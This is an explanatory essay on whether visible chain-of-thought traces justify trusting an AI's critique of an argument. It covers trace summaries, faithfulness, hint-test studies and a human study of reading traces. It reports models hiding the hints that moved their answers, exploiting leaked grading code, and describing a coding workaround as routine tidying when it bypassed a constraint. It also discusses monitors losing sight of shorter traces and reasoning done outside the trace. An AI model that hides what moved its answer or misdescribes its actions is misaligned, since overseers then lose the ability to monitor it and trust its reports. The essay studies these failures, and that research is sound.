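# Visible chain-of-thought as grounds for trusting AI critiques of arguments

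## Why a visible reasoning trace might justify trusting an AI's critique

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain-of-thought, before it gives an answer. Many AI products show users some version of this trace. When the question is whether an argument is sound, the trace looks a lot like a referee's working notes, with the objections first and the judgement at the end. A reader who can follow the trace can apparently check the judgement, and if so, has a reason to trust it beyond the developer's reputation.

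The example used throughout is invented. A newspaper prints an op-ed about Norvale, a town that closed its centre to cars. Shop takings rose 9% the following year, and the author concludes that the closure helped the shops and that another town, Marsden, should copy it. Somebody pastes the op-ed into a reasoning model, mentions that the author is a cycling lobbyist, and asks for a score out of 10. The model's trace lists three objections: the author offers no comparison town, the figures ignore inflation, and Marsden differs from Norvale. The model then gives the argument 3 out of 10.

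The three objections are the critique and the 3 out of 10 is the verdict. Many models also supply a rationale, a short justification that comes with the verdict or after it ("Weak: one before-and-after figure cannot show that the closure did anything"). A rationale may repeat points from the trace, but the model writes it after giving the score. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave models 200 moral dilemmas and had an AI judge classify the kind of argument, such as one from consequences or from an established rule, in the reasoning before each verdict and in the justification after it. For every model they could compare, the two kinds differed on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Some of that gap may be noise from the judge. Still, a reader who has seen the rationale hasn't necessarily seen the reasoning. The same is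 true of a reader who has seen only a trace summary, a shortened rewrite that some providers now show in place of the trace.

### What it takes to judge an argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* defines an argument as premises, a conclusion and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. Many logicians who study everyday arguments follow Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, whose 1977 textbook set three requirements. The premises must be acceptable, meaning true or at least reasonable to believe. They must be relevant, meaning they give the conclusion at least some support. They must also be sufficient, meaning that together they give enough support to warrant accepting the conclusion.

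Whether a premise is acceptable depends on who is judging it. The philosopher Trudy Govier, whose own three conditions are nearly the same, counts a premise as acceptable when the person hearing the argument could reasonably believe it, for instance because it is common knowledge or comes from a reliable source. Allen (2013), in *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy*, argues that a theory could use two standards, requiring true premises for a good argument and premises the audience has good grounds to believe for an argument that is good relative to that audience. A model that has only the op-ed cannot look up Norvale's tax records, so, like most newspaper readers, it has to accept the 9% provisionally and see what would follow.

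Not much would follow from the rise in takings. The figure is relevant, since a fall would have counted against the closure. But takings may have risen 9% in every town in the region, which is why the missing comparison town matters. And if prices rose 6% that year, a 9% rise in takings amounts to only about 3% more trade. Both objections concern the step from the rise in takings to the claim that the closure helped. The objection about Marsden concerns a later step, from what worked in one town to what another should do. So the op-ed's evidence is relevant but not sufficient. Henselmans and colleagues note that the reverse is impossible, because premises with no bearing on a conclusion can never add up to enough support for it.

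The author's job is a harder case because it can be relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a conflict of interest can raise a legitimate question, although textbooks used to treat any attack on the arguer as a fallacy. Its example is a Danish television debater who accused an opponent of wanting to separate church and state for personal benefit. A lobbyist might have picked an unusually good year, but that would be a fourth objection and would belong in the critique, where a reader could weigh it. If the word "lobbyist" lowers the score without any such objection, it is acting as a cue, meaning information in the prompt that should not affect the verdict, because the 9% is equally strong or weak evidence whoever reports it.

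The three requirements don't determine a single score, even when a judge applies them carefully, because how much support is enough is a matter of degree. One sensible reader might give the op-ed a 3 and another a 5. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts tests that have one correct answer, such as mathematics problems, with questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage, where perspectives conflict and reasoning diverges.

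### How reasoning models revived the hope of automated evaluation

Reasoning models learned their trade on the first sort of question. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published the recipe. Training starts from an ordinary language model and a template that tells it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model writes 16 attempts at each question. A program then checks the final answers, comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against test cases, and gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ for being correct and for using the tags properly. What counts is how an attempt compares with the rest of its group:

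$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose all 16 attempts use the tags and 4 of them reach the right answer. Each right attempt then gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the training step makes text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. Nobody grades the reasoning itself at this stage, but the traces still grew longer and began to include re-checks and changes of approach. Meanwhile, the first version's score on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese halfway through. The released model's traces are more readable partly because DeepSeek-AI added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for the share of words in the right language, accepting slightly worse performance.

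OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had already introduced o1, the first widely known model of this type, that September. On the same competition, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Researchers already wanted help with assessing arguments. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, note that having people assess arguments in large numbers is too slow and expensive to be practical. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, a proposal for using AI to improve how people form beliefs, called for experiments on which arguments, and which ways of breaking a question down, help people reach the truth when answers are hard to verify. A model that could try an approach to a competition problem, notice a mistake and back up might do something similar with an op-ed. Researchers soon applied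 the idea to AI judges, models that grade other models' output. *JudgeLRM* (2025) argued that judging needs strong reasoning skills, and *J1* (2025) described judges trained with rewards to set out criteria and draft a reference answer before giving a verdict. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, also found that reasoning models mentioned the cues that had influenced them far more often than older models did, and called this promising for explaining what models do.

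Written reasoning has helped models judge arguments modestly in tests so far. Ajjour and colleagues asked eleven models to rate and rank arguments, first directly and then after thinking step by step. The written steps helped nine of the eleven, but the largest gain was 0.075 on a scale where a perfect score is 1, and no model scored above 0.44 even with the steps. They concluded that judging argument quality was the hardest of the five argumentation skills they tested. Ocampo and colleagues had twelve models pick the better of two arguments. The best model's agreement with human choices was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That number is hard to interpret because only one crowdworker judged each pair, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed. Both teams used models from the spring of 2025 or earlier, and current systems probably do better.

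### One verdict or the whole system

When an AI evaluator is right only some of the time, its user needs to tell the good verdicts from the bad ones, and a visible reasoning trace seems to offer a way to do that. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it chose to show the model's raw thinking. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) lists trust as the first benefit, because seeing the thinking makes it "easier to understand and check its answers". It lists alignment as a separate benefit, because researchers had used contradictions between a model's thinking and its output to spot possible deception. With o1, OpenAI had instead shown users a summary and kept the raw trace for possible monitoring of the model, which it thought promising so long as the trace was "faithful and legible".

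The two benefits on Anthropic's list correspond to two kinds of trust: trust in a single verdict, such as that the Norvale op-ed deserves about 3 out of 10, and trust in the system's verdicts in general, including those whose traces nobody will read. Either kind can be justified without the other. A system with an excellent record may misjudge the Norvale op-ed, and a system with a poor record may judge it correctly and show exactly why, just as an unknown student can hand in a valid proof. Only trust in the single verdict needs defending here, and a trace offers evidence for that, while the natural evidence about a system is its track record. Even at launch, Anthropic was careful about claiming that traces justify trust in the system, conceding that models often act on factors their traces leave out and that reading traces could not yet support strong arguments about safety.

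### The case for trust

Put as an argument, the case for trusting a verdict because its trace is visible has five premises:

1. Readers see the reasoning and can follow it.
2. The trace names what moved the verdict.
3. The verdict depends on the written steps.
4. Checking the steps therefore checks the verdict.
5. Readers shown a trace get better at accepting right verdicts and rejecting wrong ones.

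If all five hold, someone who reads the Norvale trace and finds nothing wrong with it has a good reason to accept the 3.

The first premise is that the reader can see the trace and understand it well enough to recognize, for example, why a comparison town would matter. The next two are about the model, and together they make up most of what researchers mean by faithfulness, the degree to which a trace correctly reports what produced the answer. In a separate post on whether people can rely on chain-of-thought, Anthropic described the ideal as a trace that readers can understand and that truly describes what the model was thinking. Plausibility is the usual word for how convincing a trace is to readers, and a trace can be plausible without being faithful.

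In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) split faithfulness into several requirements, two of which match the second and third premises. Completeness requires the trace to disclose every important influence on the answer, but not every calculation inside the network. Causal dependence requires that changing the written steps would change the answer.

Norvale shows how these two differ. Suppose the model would have given the op-ed a 6 if it had written down no objections and seen no mention of lobbying. Writing out the objections lowers the score to 4, and the word "lobbyist" lowers it to 3. The verdict then depends on the written steps, but the trace is incomplete because it leaves out the lobbying. Suppose instead that the word "lobbyist" had no effect, and that the three weaknesses had fixed the score at 3 before the model began writing the trace. The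 trace then names everything that mattered, but deleting or rewriting it would not change the score.

The fourth premise is that a reader can audit a critique by checking an accurate trace, and much of its appeal comes from mathematics. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. In the trace, the model squares the two sides, adds 25 to 144, takes the square root of 169 to get 13, and sums the three sides to reach 30 cm. A reader who has checked each line has checked the answer, because nothing else could make it wrong. The premise applies the same idea to arguments. The reader looks through the op-ed, sees that it has no comparison town and no adjustment for inflation, considers how Marsden differs from Norvale, and takes this to confirm the low score.

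The last premise is about how people use a trace, and the other four do not guarantee it. Even when a trace is readable, complete and decisive, readers might skim it and accept the verdict. Testing this premise therefore requires experiments on people, using verdicts that the experimenters already know to be right or wrong. One useful measure is false trust, the share of the verdicts a person accepts that are wrong. Someone who accepts 20 verdicts, 5 of them wrong, has a false trust of 25%. If the premise is true, showing the trace should lower that figure without making people suspicious of everything, because a reader who rejects every verdict avoids false trust but gets no use from the correct ones.

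## What readers are shown and how well they understand it

The first premise of the case for trust is that readers see the reasoning and can follow it. Most users of the best-known commercial models no longer see it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed its raw thinking, but newer models from Anthropic return a summary at most, as do OpenAI's and Google's. People who run downloadable open-weight models still get the whole trace. Even they may not understand it well enough to audit it, because in tests, readers did little better than chance at identifying which sentences of a trace had influenced the model.

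### What the companies display

According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude, no setting currently returns the raw trace, but developers can ask for a summary. On recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, developers who don't ask for one get an empty summary field and an encrypted copy of the trace, which Anthropic's servers can decode when the conversation continues. Earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full trace. The Claude 4 models then returned summaries, although in October 2025 Anthropic was still telling customers with a rare need for the full text to contact its sales team.

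A user who cannot see the original reasoning trace might ask the model to write out its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse. A model that agreed would still be writing new text after the trace, and the user could not compare that rationale with the original.

OpenAI withheld o1's raw reasoning traces from the start and still withholds raw traces for the models it hosts. In June 2026 its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, offered only a summary, and only to developers who requested one. That was before GPT-6 Astra's release in September, but Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, lists the same summary option in documentation that uses Astra as its example. Developers using Google's Gemini 3 models can likewise switch on "thought summaries" but can't see the raw traces.

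These rules cover the interfaces that developers build on. An outside company's app can show its users at most what the interface returns, and its developer can choose to show less. So somebody who pastes the Norvale op-ed into such an app may see a summary of the reasoning or only the score of 3 out of 10.

Open-weight models are the exception, since whoever runs DeepSeek-R1 gets every word it writes between its reasoning tags. OpenRouter, another service that gives developers access to many models, says in its documentation, *Reasoning Tokens*, that models generally return their reasoning but OpenAI's o-series does not. A developer who has the raw trace may still keep it from users. OpenAI recommends this for its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, which it published in August 2025. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), it told developers to use the trace for analysis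 and safety research and to show end users a summary. It said ChatGPT already worked this way, with a summarizer model that reviews the text and blocks harmful content.

The companies have several reasons for hiding traces. OpenAI worries that a raw trace may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions to the model. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, mentions a commercial reason, which is that a rival can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, and the reasoning steps are worth copying. This reason will probably persist, because a competitor can learn more from a trace that reveals more about how to solve a problem.

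### How a summary is made and what it can lose

While the reasoning model works, a second model summarizes its trace piece by piece, so that users can read the summary as it is produced. Anthropic specifies that the summarizer is a different model from the one the developer chose, and that the reasoning model never receives the summary. The Norvale reader therefore sees text written by a model that did not reach the verdict. Even if the trace is faithful, the summary may not be, and a reader without the trace cannot compare the two.

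A reader can at least find out how much text lies behind the summary, because the interface reports how many tokens, or word fragments, the model produced. In one of OpenAI's sample responses, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (86%) are hidden reasoning. Anthropic charges for the full trace even when it returns an empty reasoning field, so a reader can estimate the trace's length from the bill.

For some questions the loss hardly matters. Anthropic's guide uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The sample summary has three lines of arithmetic:

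$$1071 = 2 \times 462 + 147$$
$$462 = 3 \times 147 + 21$$
$$147 = 7 \times 21 + 0$$

The answer is 21, the last remainder before zero. Anyone who knows the method can check each line in a few seconds. The original trace may have been longer and included a false start, but the three lines prove the result regardless of what the summarizer left out.

OpenAI's sample summary is for an easier question, the capital of France, and it is less reassuring. In it, the model considers adding "just a hint of that charm" to its answer, since Paris is known for its art and culture, and also resolves to avoid fluff. The answer itself is a single plain sentence. The model may have considered a livelier answer and dropped the idea. The summarizer may also have made a passing thought sound like a plan, or padded a nearly empty trace. A reader can't tell which, though in this case the answer is correct regardless.

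Summarizing the reasoning can matter a good deal with an op-ed. Suppose the raw Norvale trace runs to 2,000 words, mostly about the missing comparison town, inflation and Marsden, with one short sentence remarking that a cycling lobbyist would say this. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas. But a summarizer has to identify those ideas from the text alone, with no information about what moved the score, so it could quite reasonably keep the three objections and drop the remark about lobbying. The reader would then see cleaner reasoning than the model produced. A summary can also leave out hesitation. If the model went back and forth between a 3 and a 5 for several paragraphs, seeing that would help the reader judge how firmly to hold the 3, but a summary could easily report only the final score.

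A summary is easier to follow than a raw trace because it is shorter, and some raw traces, like those of DeepSeek-R1's first version, are close to unreadable. Summarizing such a trace would help readers understand the model's objections but give them less evidence of how it arrived at its score.

### Astra writes less of its reasoning down

A summarizer has only the trace to work from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives evidence that GPT-6 Astra's traces contain less than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

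OpenAI's test resembles what a human auditor would do. Astra carries out a task, and then a second model, the monitor, reads the trace and answers a question about what Astra did. In some tasks the question is whether a hint in the prompt influenced the answer. In others it is which steps Astra took to solve a problem that has only a few possible solutions, or whether its output has some property that OpenAI can measure independently. OpenAI compares the monitor's replies with the truth and scores them with a measure called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean:

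$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero.

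In the tests where Astra wrote as it normally would, its traces scored lower than Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, which often leave out or weaken the evidence the monitor needs, and to its more frequent empty or nearly empty ones. The gap was especially large at the medium reasoning setting, where Astra wrote much less than Sol.

The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer traces, so Astra can still write informative ones. But it persisted in two sets of tasks. In one, which used health questions, OpenAI's change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while the trace gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change. Astra's final answers to the same questions acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did, which helps readers who see only the answer.

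Wording made a smaller difference. In coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code tidying, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not take this as evidence of deliberate concealment. Still, a reader of the op-ed critique would face the same difficulty if the model called the evidence "somewhat limited" in its trace but had treated it as worthless.

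One explanation for the short traces is that Astra needs to write less. OpenAI tested it with reasoning switched off, a mode it doesn't plan to offer users, and found that it could do far more than earlier models in the same mode. This included tasks that require an immediate number, where a model can't include its working in the answer. OpenAI also cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. These suggest that the length of task a model can manage without a trace may have grown about tenfold. If later models decline in the same way, OpenAI expects that it will soon be much less confident that its current monitoring can detect misbehaviour.

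A system that can do competition mathematics without notes can presumably notice just as easily that an op-ed has no comparison town. Its entire trace might read "weak causal evidence, 3/10". That could be an accurate record of everything the model wrote and still give an auditor no reasoning to check. It would also be hard to interpret, because a very short trace from an older model would suggest that the model had barely considered the question, whereas one from Astra might follow a thorough assessment that it never wrote down.

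### The dispute over Astra's design

Most of the public argument about Astra has concerned its architecture. In a standard transformer, text passes once through a stack of distinct layers, and the model then produces the next token. OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of Astra. Kahn explains that a model of this kind sends its calculations through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Studies have found that such models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The model does some of its reasoning in the extra passes, which produce no text.

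After the news site The Information reported this at the start of September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, told general readers that the model did more of its thinking beyond human oversight. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

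Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of the method to keep the reasoning legible. He agreed that monitoring traces might become harder, but for reasons unrelated to this change of architecture. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that the amount of reasoning Astra can do between written words has a ceiling, because the model builds up no unlimited hidden memory over a task and there is presumably some number of passes after which more of them stop helping. The essay still counts the design as a step towards models whose reasoning is more opaque. Several experts Kahn interviewed shared this worry, and were less troubled by Astra's own traces than by the prospect of other companies copying the method and taking it further.

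OpenAI measured the short traces directly, but outsiders can't yet say how much the recurrent layers contributed to them. Pachocki promised to publish more about the architecture. Redwood Research has proposed a firmer commitment, in which companies would regularly publish how much complex reasoning their architectures allow outside the trace, and outsiders would verify it. Readers can't use a nearly empty trace to audit a critique, whether the model left things out because of recurrent layers or because it had become good enough to work without writing out its steps.

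OpenAI deserves some credit for making this argument possible. Pachocki and Greenblatt both helped write a 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure how informative their traces are and report the results when they release a model. OpenAI did so, even though the results were unflattering.

### An experiment on reading traces

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers given a complete, long trace in plain English can tell how the model used what it wrote. They asked whether people can pick out the earlier sentence on which a later one depended.

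The researchers first had to establish the right answers. They took a trace, chose a target sentence, and deleted one earlier sentence, leaving the other sentences and the question the model was answering in place. Then they had the model write the target sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the target had depended on the deleted sentence. They repeated this for each earlier sentence except the one directly before the target, since a model that loses its latest sentence will simply write it again.

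An AI judge rated the similarity of the two versions on a ten-point scale. Levy and colleagues counted ratings of 2 or below as a change and 8 or above as no change, and set aside the rest. They checked 200 of the judge's ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

The traces came from two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, each working on the same 15 school arithmetic problems. The researchers made 50 multiple-choice questions from these 30 traces. Each question showed the trace up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Exactly one of the four had changed the target sentence when the researchers deleted it. As a hint, participants also saw the first few words the model wrote when that sentence was missing.

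One problem concerns James, who runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, each of 60 metres. How far does he run in a week? (The answer is 540 metres.) The target sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the four candidates are:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

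According to the hint, without the important sentence the target would have begun "So first, maybe I should find".

The correct answer is C. When the researchers deleted it, the model started to plan its calculation instead of going on to list the facts one at a time. B looks like the obvious choice because it is the only one of the four that contains the number in the target. But the model doesn't need B for the length of a sprint, since the original question is still in its input and also gives 60 metres.

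Eighty people took the test. All had English as their first language and at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers paid bonuses for high scores. On average they got 29% of the 50 questions right, where guessing would give 25%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A background in science or engineering made no detectable difference, nor did familiarity with AI reasoning text or taking longer over a question. The median answer took 44 seconds, so people don't seem to have been clicking at random.

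Even when at least half the participants agreed about how the model had used its text, they were more often wrong than right. They reached this level of agreement on 25 of the 50 questions, and the sentence they chose was correct on 10 of those (40%), which is still better than chance. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions; the main text consistently gives 40%.)

### What the 29% measures

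The sprint question shows that people may follow some AI reasoning even when they answer this test incorrectly. Someone who chose B may have understood the arithmetic perfectly, since B does support the statement that each sprint is 60 metres, in the ordinary sense that a premise supports a conclusion. The test marks B wrong because the model could find the same fact elsewhere. If a trace contains a fact twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, and then neither copy counts as important even though the model needs one of them.

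The test can also count changes that don't affect the result. In another problem, 16 students remain after some of a dance class have chosen a style, and the model needs to find a quarter of them. The target sentence divides 16 by 4. When the researchers deleted an earlier sentence, the model started to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead. Both calculations give 4, but the method treats the second version as a different sentence, so the deleted sentence counts as a cause. Most participants still got this question right, so the issue doesn't always lower their scores.

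A more technical weakness is that Levy and colleagues made the models pick the most probable next word every time. This kept random variation from affecting the comparison, but it also magnifies tiny effects. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of starting its next sentence with "Each" and a 49% chance of starting with "So". If deleting an earlier sentence shifts two points from "Each" to "So", the choice flips, and the rest of the new sentence may be completely different. It would be more informative to generate a hundred continuations with the earlier sentence and a hundred without it, and count how often the meaning changed.

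Not every surprising answer is a quirk of this kind. In a problem about buying 16 glasses with a discount on every second one, the model reaches the correct total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" This doubt depended on the first words of the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight on to state the total. Most participants thought the doubt depended on the sentence that calculates the discounted price. Whether a model stops to check its work is surely more than a matter of phrasing, and here it depended on filler that any sensible reader would skip.

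Participants also scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen-3's (20.9%, which is worse than guessing). A study of only one model would have found human intuition either weak but useful (DeepSeek-R1) or misleading (Qwen-3). Each model had only about 25 questions, so some of this difference may come from which ones the researchers happened to select. Either way, the 29% average shouldn't be assumed to apply to reasoning models in general. Levy and colleagues expect the problem to extend beyond arithmetic but did not test that, and they could not run the experiment on Claude or ChatGPT because outsiders have no access to those models' reasoning.

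Nothing in the result suggests that the Norvale reader would struggle to understand the objection that the op-ed has no comparison town, and the reader can check the op-ed to see whether it is true. Judging how the model used the objection is much less safe. A reader who sees the inflation objection followed by "so this is weak evidence" will naturally assume that the first produced the second, but the experiment gives good reason to doubt such assumptions, even when everyone who reads the trace makes the same one. Levy and colleagues regenerated single sentences, not answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether deleting the objection would change the final score.

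The comprehension half of the premise is defensible if "follow the reasoning" means understanding what each step claims, but very doubtful if it means being able to tell from the text how the model got from one step to the next. The fourth premise, that checking the steps checks the verdict, requires some of the second kind of understanding, because readers can't test the verdict by checking steps unless they know which steps it depends on.

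### Readable traces and useful ones

All the traces in the experiment were in fluent English, but evidently that wasn't enough to make them transparent. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 had already shown that models can reason well without writing fluently. Training that rewards only correct answers favours text that helps the model, whether or not it helps a person.

The length of reasoning traces is a further difficulty, which the experiment mostly avoided. To reduce the burden on participants, it used target sentences only from the first 20 sentences of each trace. OpenAI says its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words, many times the length of a newspaper op-ed. Few people would read that much to check a score out of 10.

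Even an AI reader can misread a long trace. OpenAI's staff reviewed the results for Astra and found that some of Sol's apparent failures were the monitor's mistakes. In two cases, a long trace led the monitor to mistake the order of events, such as whether the user had approved before or after the model ran some code. In other cases, the monitor treated innocent work as suspicious because the model had tried a shortcut and later removed it.

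A trace about the op-ed could mislead a human reader in a similar way. It might raise the possibility early on that the 9% covers only shops that stayed open, and only 40 sentences later cite a line in the op-ed that rules this out. A reader who skims the trace could easily think the model had found a fourth flaw. A good summary would avoid this by omitting the episode, but then a reader with the same suspicion couldn't tell that the trace had already addressed it.

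## Whether the trace names what moved the verdict

The second premise of the case for trust is that the trace names what moved the verdict. If it doesn't, a reader who has the whole trace and understands every line can still be misled by what the model left out. Researchers have mostly tested this premise on multiple-choice exam questions, by planting a suggested answer and checking whether models that follow the suggestion mention it. Models often don't, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often. Published estimates of how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges the suggestion range from 39% to 95%.

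### What faithfulness requires

A faithful trace, one that correctly reports what produced the answer, can still be unconvincing. If the model had written "the author lobbies for cyclists, so 3 out of 10", its trace might have been faithful, but it would have convinced nobody. A trace listing three sensible objections would convince most people, even if the score really came from the word "lobbyist".

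Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful trace: completeness, causal dependence, causal relevance and soundness. Completeness and causal dependence underlie the second and third premises. Causal relevance means that each step matters to the answer, so a step is irrelevant if the model would give the same answer with that step replaced by its opposite. Soundness means that the steps meet the appropriate standards of reasoning, such as logic or, in a legal case, the law.

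A single trace can break several of these requirements at once. If the prompt for the triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm includes a false line giving their sum as 32, a model may copy that figure into its last step without mentioning where it came from. The earlier steps then had no effect on the answer, and the trace omits the source of the answer. In another of Barez and colleagues' examples, a model wrongly calculates the longest side as 16, then a few lines later uses 13 to add up the perimeter. Its answer is right but doesn't follow from the steps as written.

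Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three requirements, because a model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately has surely written a faithful trace. Barez and colleagues accept for this reason that soundness isn't strictly required, but they still call all four requirements jointly necessary. Unsoundness is also the only one of the four failures that readers can find for themselves, because a bad inference appears in the text. Checking completeness takes experiments, since the text doesn't show what was left out.

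### How a hint test works

The standard experiment is the hint test, which has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint. Say it picks A.
2. Researchers ask again, adding a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is C".
3. If the model now picks C, they count the hint as having influenced it. If it stays with A or moves to B or D, they set the case aside.
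4. For the influenced cases, a judge (usually another AI model) reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The result is the share of influenced cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. It needs a correction because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, and we can't expect a trace to acknowledge a hint that had no effect.

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions twice, first without a hint and then with one. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 30 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 10. Those 10 switches must be random, since nothing pointed to those options. If random switches land evenly, at about 5 per option, then about 5 of the 30 switches to the hinted option were also random, and the hint caused the other 25. If 10 of the 30 traces acknowledge the hint, the raw acknowledgment rate is 10 out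 of 30, or 33%, and the rate corrected for random switches is 10 out of 25, or 40%.

The advantage of this design is that the researchers know one thing the trace should mention, the hint they planted. Traces that mention the hint every time may still omit other influences that nobody tested, so a high score is only weak evidence that traces can be trusted, though a low score is strong evidence that they can't.

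### The results that started the worry

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which could reason step by step but had no special training for it. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin's team sometimes arranged the options in the prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. The models often followed the pattern without mentioning it. When such biases favoured wrong answers, accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks, and the models wrote detailed justifications for their mistakes.

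Two years later, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint tests on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The company reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When the hint was a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, Claude acknowledged it 41% of the time and R1 19%.

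Traces that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than traces that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting hints to save space, and a long, thorough-looking trace is no sign of a complete one. When Anthropic trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet further on hard mathematics and coding problems, the rate at which it acknowledged hints rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of exam questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following wrong hints. The models learned to follow them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

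Anthropic acknowledged that its exams with planted answers were artificial. It also noted that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a trace, and that a harder task might force them to write out their real reasoning.

### Thirty models in 2026

Anthropic later described hint tests as uninformative in its safety reports for several models released in 2025, because the newer models had almost stopped using hints. A 2026 replication found this was mistaken. It tested six types of hint on thirty models: ten Claude, ten GPT, four Gemini and six open-weight. The questions came from MMLU, a broad collection of academic exam questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

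All thirty models followed wrong hints some of the time. The newer Claude models did so less than the ones Chen and colleagues had tested, though Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of the ten in the replication. The newest GPT-5.6 and Gemini Flash models had the highest rates of all. The type of hint mattered a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user's wrong suggestion but often followed a snippet of leaked grading code. Another hint was a small black square that marked one option in each of ten worked examples and again in the real question, with no instruction explaining what it meant. Sonnet 4.5 followed the square on 24% of the questions where that could be tested.

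In the replication, all thirty models were less likely to acknowledge a hint that pointed to the correct answer than one that pointed to a wrong answer, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. At that median, a model that acknowledged 70% of the wrong hints it followed would acknowledge only 36% of the right ones.

The real difference is probably smaller than 34 points, for two reasons. First, the judge required the trace to rely on the hint as well as mention it, and a model given the right answer may mention the hint and then find a genuine argument for that answer. Counting every mention cut the median gap to 21 points. Second, the chance correction assumes that random switches are spread evenly across the options, which isn't true for right hints. A right hint counts only on a question that the model first got wrong, and models often get such questions right on a second try.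 The replication therefore asked these questions five times without a hint and dropped any that the model ever got right, about 41% of them, which left a median gap of 19 points. Making both adjustments might shrink the gap further, and for most models the right-hint figures are based on a few dozen questions. But the direction was the same in all thirty models after either adjustment.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 by Cornish and Rogers. On 445 logic puzzles, the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

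One plausible explanation is that correct answers are easy to argue for. Once a hint has drawn the model's attention to the right option, the model can find good reasons for it without citing the hint. An argument for a wrong answer has a gap, which the model can sometimes fill only by citing the hint.

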